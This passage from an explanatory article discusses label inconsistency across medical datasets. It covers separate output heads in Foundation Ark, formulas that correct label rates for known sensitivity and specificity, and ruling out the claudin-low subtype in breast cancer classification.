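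The patients differed too. MIMIC-IV covers people admitted to hospital with acute illness, whose blood tests may change quickly, while the Munich records cover patients over years of treatment. Lübberstedt and colleagues say that diagnosis codes alone aren't enough to separate the effects of coding from those of a different population. Reviewing a sample of the Boston charts by the German rules could begin to separate them.

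### One output for each source

Another approach keeps the labels separate, so they don't need translating. Ma, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Ark*, trained one network on several chest X-ray collections and gave each collection its own output layer, or head. All the heads use the same image features, but each learns only from its own collection's original labels. No single output therefore has to average the NIH's "pneumonia" with Stanford's where the two conflict.

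Training on all the collections at once hardly worked. The team suspects that adding up the losses from all the heads weakened the signal for updating the network. The team instead trained on one collection after another and repeated the cycle to keep the network from losing what it had learned from earlier ones. A second copy of the network, which kept a running average of the first one's weights, also helped prevent this loss.

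The larger of the team's two models was trained on 704,363 labelled images. Ma and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained on 926,028 X-rays without their labels. After further training on each collection, Ark scored 95.1 to the other network's 91.7 on VinDr-CXR, 89.1 to 88.4 on Stanford's collection and 83.05 to 83.04 on the NIH's. Inconsistent labels can therefore still help a network learn useful features. But each test used a new head trained on that collection's labels, so the results don't show whether the "pneumonia" outputs of two heads refer to the same condition.

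In *Ark+*, a successor published in 2026, Ma, Pang and colleagues tested the approach on retinal photographs and in simulations where hospitals keep their data private. *Foundation X* (2025) uses a shared network to locate and outline structures as well as classify images.

Using separate heads requires a record of where each label came from, which most developers have. Nobody has to understand the labels during training, which Ma and colleagues present as an advantage because consolidating labels by hand is laborious. But a doctor later has to decide which head to read. The heads' outputs can also differ for reasons other than what the labels mean. A head trained on the Kaggle labels, which are positive far more often, will tend to give higher probabilities than one trained on the NIH labels, even if both groups of labellers had used the same definition.

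In the two-hospital example, a model with two heads would reproduce A's and B's labels perfectly. A third hospital could choose between the heads by labelling a few of its own patients. If it followed one of the two definitions without errors, 20 randomly chosen patients would identify the right head more than 99% of the time, because at least one would almost certainly lie between the thresholds. If the hospital used a threshold of −0.35, neither head would fit, and it would need to train a new one.

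### Correcting for known error rates

Sometimes researchers know how often a label is wrong, perhaps from a review of charts or from several independent indicators. They can then correct the rate at which the label occurs. Let $\pi$ be the true rate of the construct and $q$ the observed rate of the label. Collecting the terms that contain $\pi$ in the earlier formula for the share of positive labels gives

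$$q = (1 - \text{specificity}) + \pi\,(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1),$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

In the invented county A, police arrested 21.2% of the people released, and arrest as a label for reoffending had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 98%. The formula gives 0.192 / 0.48, or 40%, which is the true reoffending rate. In county B, with an arrest rate of 11.2%, a sensitivity of 25% and the same specificity, it gives 0.092 / 0.23, also 40%, so the false difference between the counties disappears. The correction needs error rates from each site, because using A's error rates for both would give B a corrected rate of only 19%.

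The correction is also fragile when the label misses most cases. Suppose a diagnosis code has a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 99%, close to the averages for the two children's hospitals. If 2.9% of patients have the code, the corrected rate is 0.019 / 0.19, or 10%. The table shows what happens if 10% of patients are ill but the assumed error rates are slightly wrong.

| Actual sensitivity | Actual specificity | Patients with the code | Corrected rate, assuming 20% and 99% |
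|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 2.9% | 10.0% |
| 25% | 99% | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| 20% | 98% | 3.8% | 14.7% |
| 20% | 100% | 2.0% | 5.3% |

A one-point change in specificity matters more here than a five-point change in sensitivity, because most patients are well and even a small rise in the false positive rate adds many codes. The correction can also exaggerate a difference that isn't real. If two hospitals had the same share of ill patients but sensitivities of 20% and 25%, the second would record 17% more codes. After correction with the first hospital's error rates, the second would appear to have 26% more illness.

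Dividing by 0.19 also multiplies random variation by about five. In a sample of 2,000 patients, an observed rate of 2.9% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. The corrected rate would range from roughly 6% to 14%, even if the error rates were exactly right.

The same formula can convert a model's probability of the label into a probability of the construct if sensitivity and specificity are the same for everyone at the site. In county A, a 30% chance of arrest would become a 58% chance of reoffending. A 60% chance of arrest would become 121%, an impossible result that would show that some reoffenders are more likely to be arrested than others, as people who offend often probably are.

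Different thresholds violate the assumption completely. If B's definition of illness is right, A's label has a specificity of 100% and an average sensitivity of 66%, and dividing A's rate of 50% by 0.66 correctly gives 75.8%. But A's label marks every patient above A's threshold as ill and misses every ill patient below it. A model trained on A's labels gives the patients between the two thresholds a probability of 0, and dividing 0 by 0.66 still gives 0. The formula therefore gives the correct proportion of patients who are ill by B's definition but can't identify the ones A missed.

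### Ruling out an impossible answer

Liu and colleagues tested a repair that changes only the answers a model may give, not the inputs or the labels. They had trained their breast cancer classifier to recognise six subtypes from the activity of 412 genes in tumours from the METABRIC collection. The two test cohorts were labelled under PAM50, a standard that lacks one of those subtypes, claudin-low. Before testing, they ranked each gene's activity within each cohort to make measurements from different laboratory platforms comparable. This harmonised the inputs but couldn't add claudin-low to the test labels.

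In the larger cohort, the model called 75 of 987 tumours claudin-low. When Liu and colleagues set the probability of claudin-low to zero, the model gave its next most likely answer instead. Accuracy rose to 79.74%, which means that 59 of the 75 second choices matched the labels. In the smaller cohort of 266 tumours, accuracy rose to 68.42%, a gain of 14 tumours. Two other types of model, tested on 694 patients from the larger cohort, also improved by 3.5 and 5.9 points.

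The gain came from scoring the classifier by the rules that the annotators had followed. Its weights were the same, and so were its answers for the other 912 tumours. The average F1 score across subtypes also rose, from 0.585 when it included a zero for claudin-low to 0.702 when it covered only the five possible subtypes, although the predictions were the same.

Some of the 75 tumours may well be claudin-low by METABRIC's standard. On METABRIC's test patients, 73% of a related model's claudin-low predictions were correct. If the same were true in the new cohort, the restriction would have replaced many predictions that were correct by METABRIC's standard with ones that were correct under PAM50. The restriction is sensible if the user wants PAM50 subtypes, but it gives no reason to think PAM50 describes these tumours better.

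Liu and colleagues also tried to discover the missing subtype without being told about it. They used a standard procedure that estimates how common each class is in a new cohort from the model's predictions, without using labels, then adjusts the predictions to match. It estimated that 7.5% of the larger cohort and 7.2% of the smaller one were claudin-low, although neither cohort had any claudin-low labels. The procedure could not distinguish a class that the annotators never used from one that was rare. A second method, which compared statistical models with different sets of classes, wrongly identified a class as missing in 27 of 30 simulated cohorts that had every class.

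A simple rule based on the estimated class proportions found the missing classes almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.995, in simulations where neither the gene measurements nor the class proportions had changed. With the largest changes in both, its score fell to 0.543. Real cohorts usually differ in both ways, so Liu and colleagues advise taking the list of allowed classes from the cohort's documentation. They warn against taking it from the test labels, which would leak information about the answers.

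With claudin-low ruled out, the same adjustment for class proportions raised accuracy further, to 80.65% and 74.06%. It helped more in the smaller cohort, whose mix of subtypes was further from METABRIC's. In the larger cohort, it lowered the average F1 score from 0.757 to 0.737 because it favoured common subtypes over rare ones.

Retraining with five classes worked about as well as restricting the answers. When the team removed the 91 claudin-low tumours from the training data, the new model's accuracy was 80.04% in the larger cohort and 69.55% in the smaller. When the team instead relabelled those tumours as basal-like, the subtype they seem to resemble most, accuracy was 76.90% and 72.18%. Relabelling is a crosswalk that sends a whole class to one neighbour, but the original model's second-ranked subtypes for tumours it had labelled claudin-low were more varied. Among the 694 patients,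 it moved 34 of 64 such tumours to basal-like, 19 to luminal A and the rest to three other subtypes.

In the simulations that compared merging classes with dropping them, dropping claudin-low from the labels lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and dropping luminal A, the most common subtype, lowered it by 11.3. A merger that recorded luminal B tumours as luminal A lowered it most, by 12.0 points. The model was still 79.4% accurate, so a developer who saw only that figure would have had little reason to suspect a mismatch.
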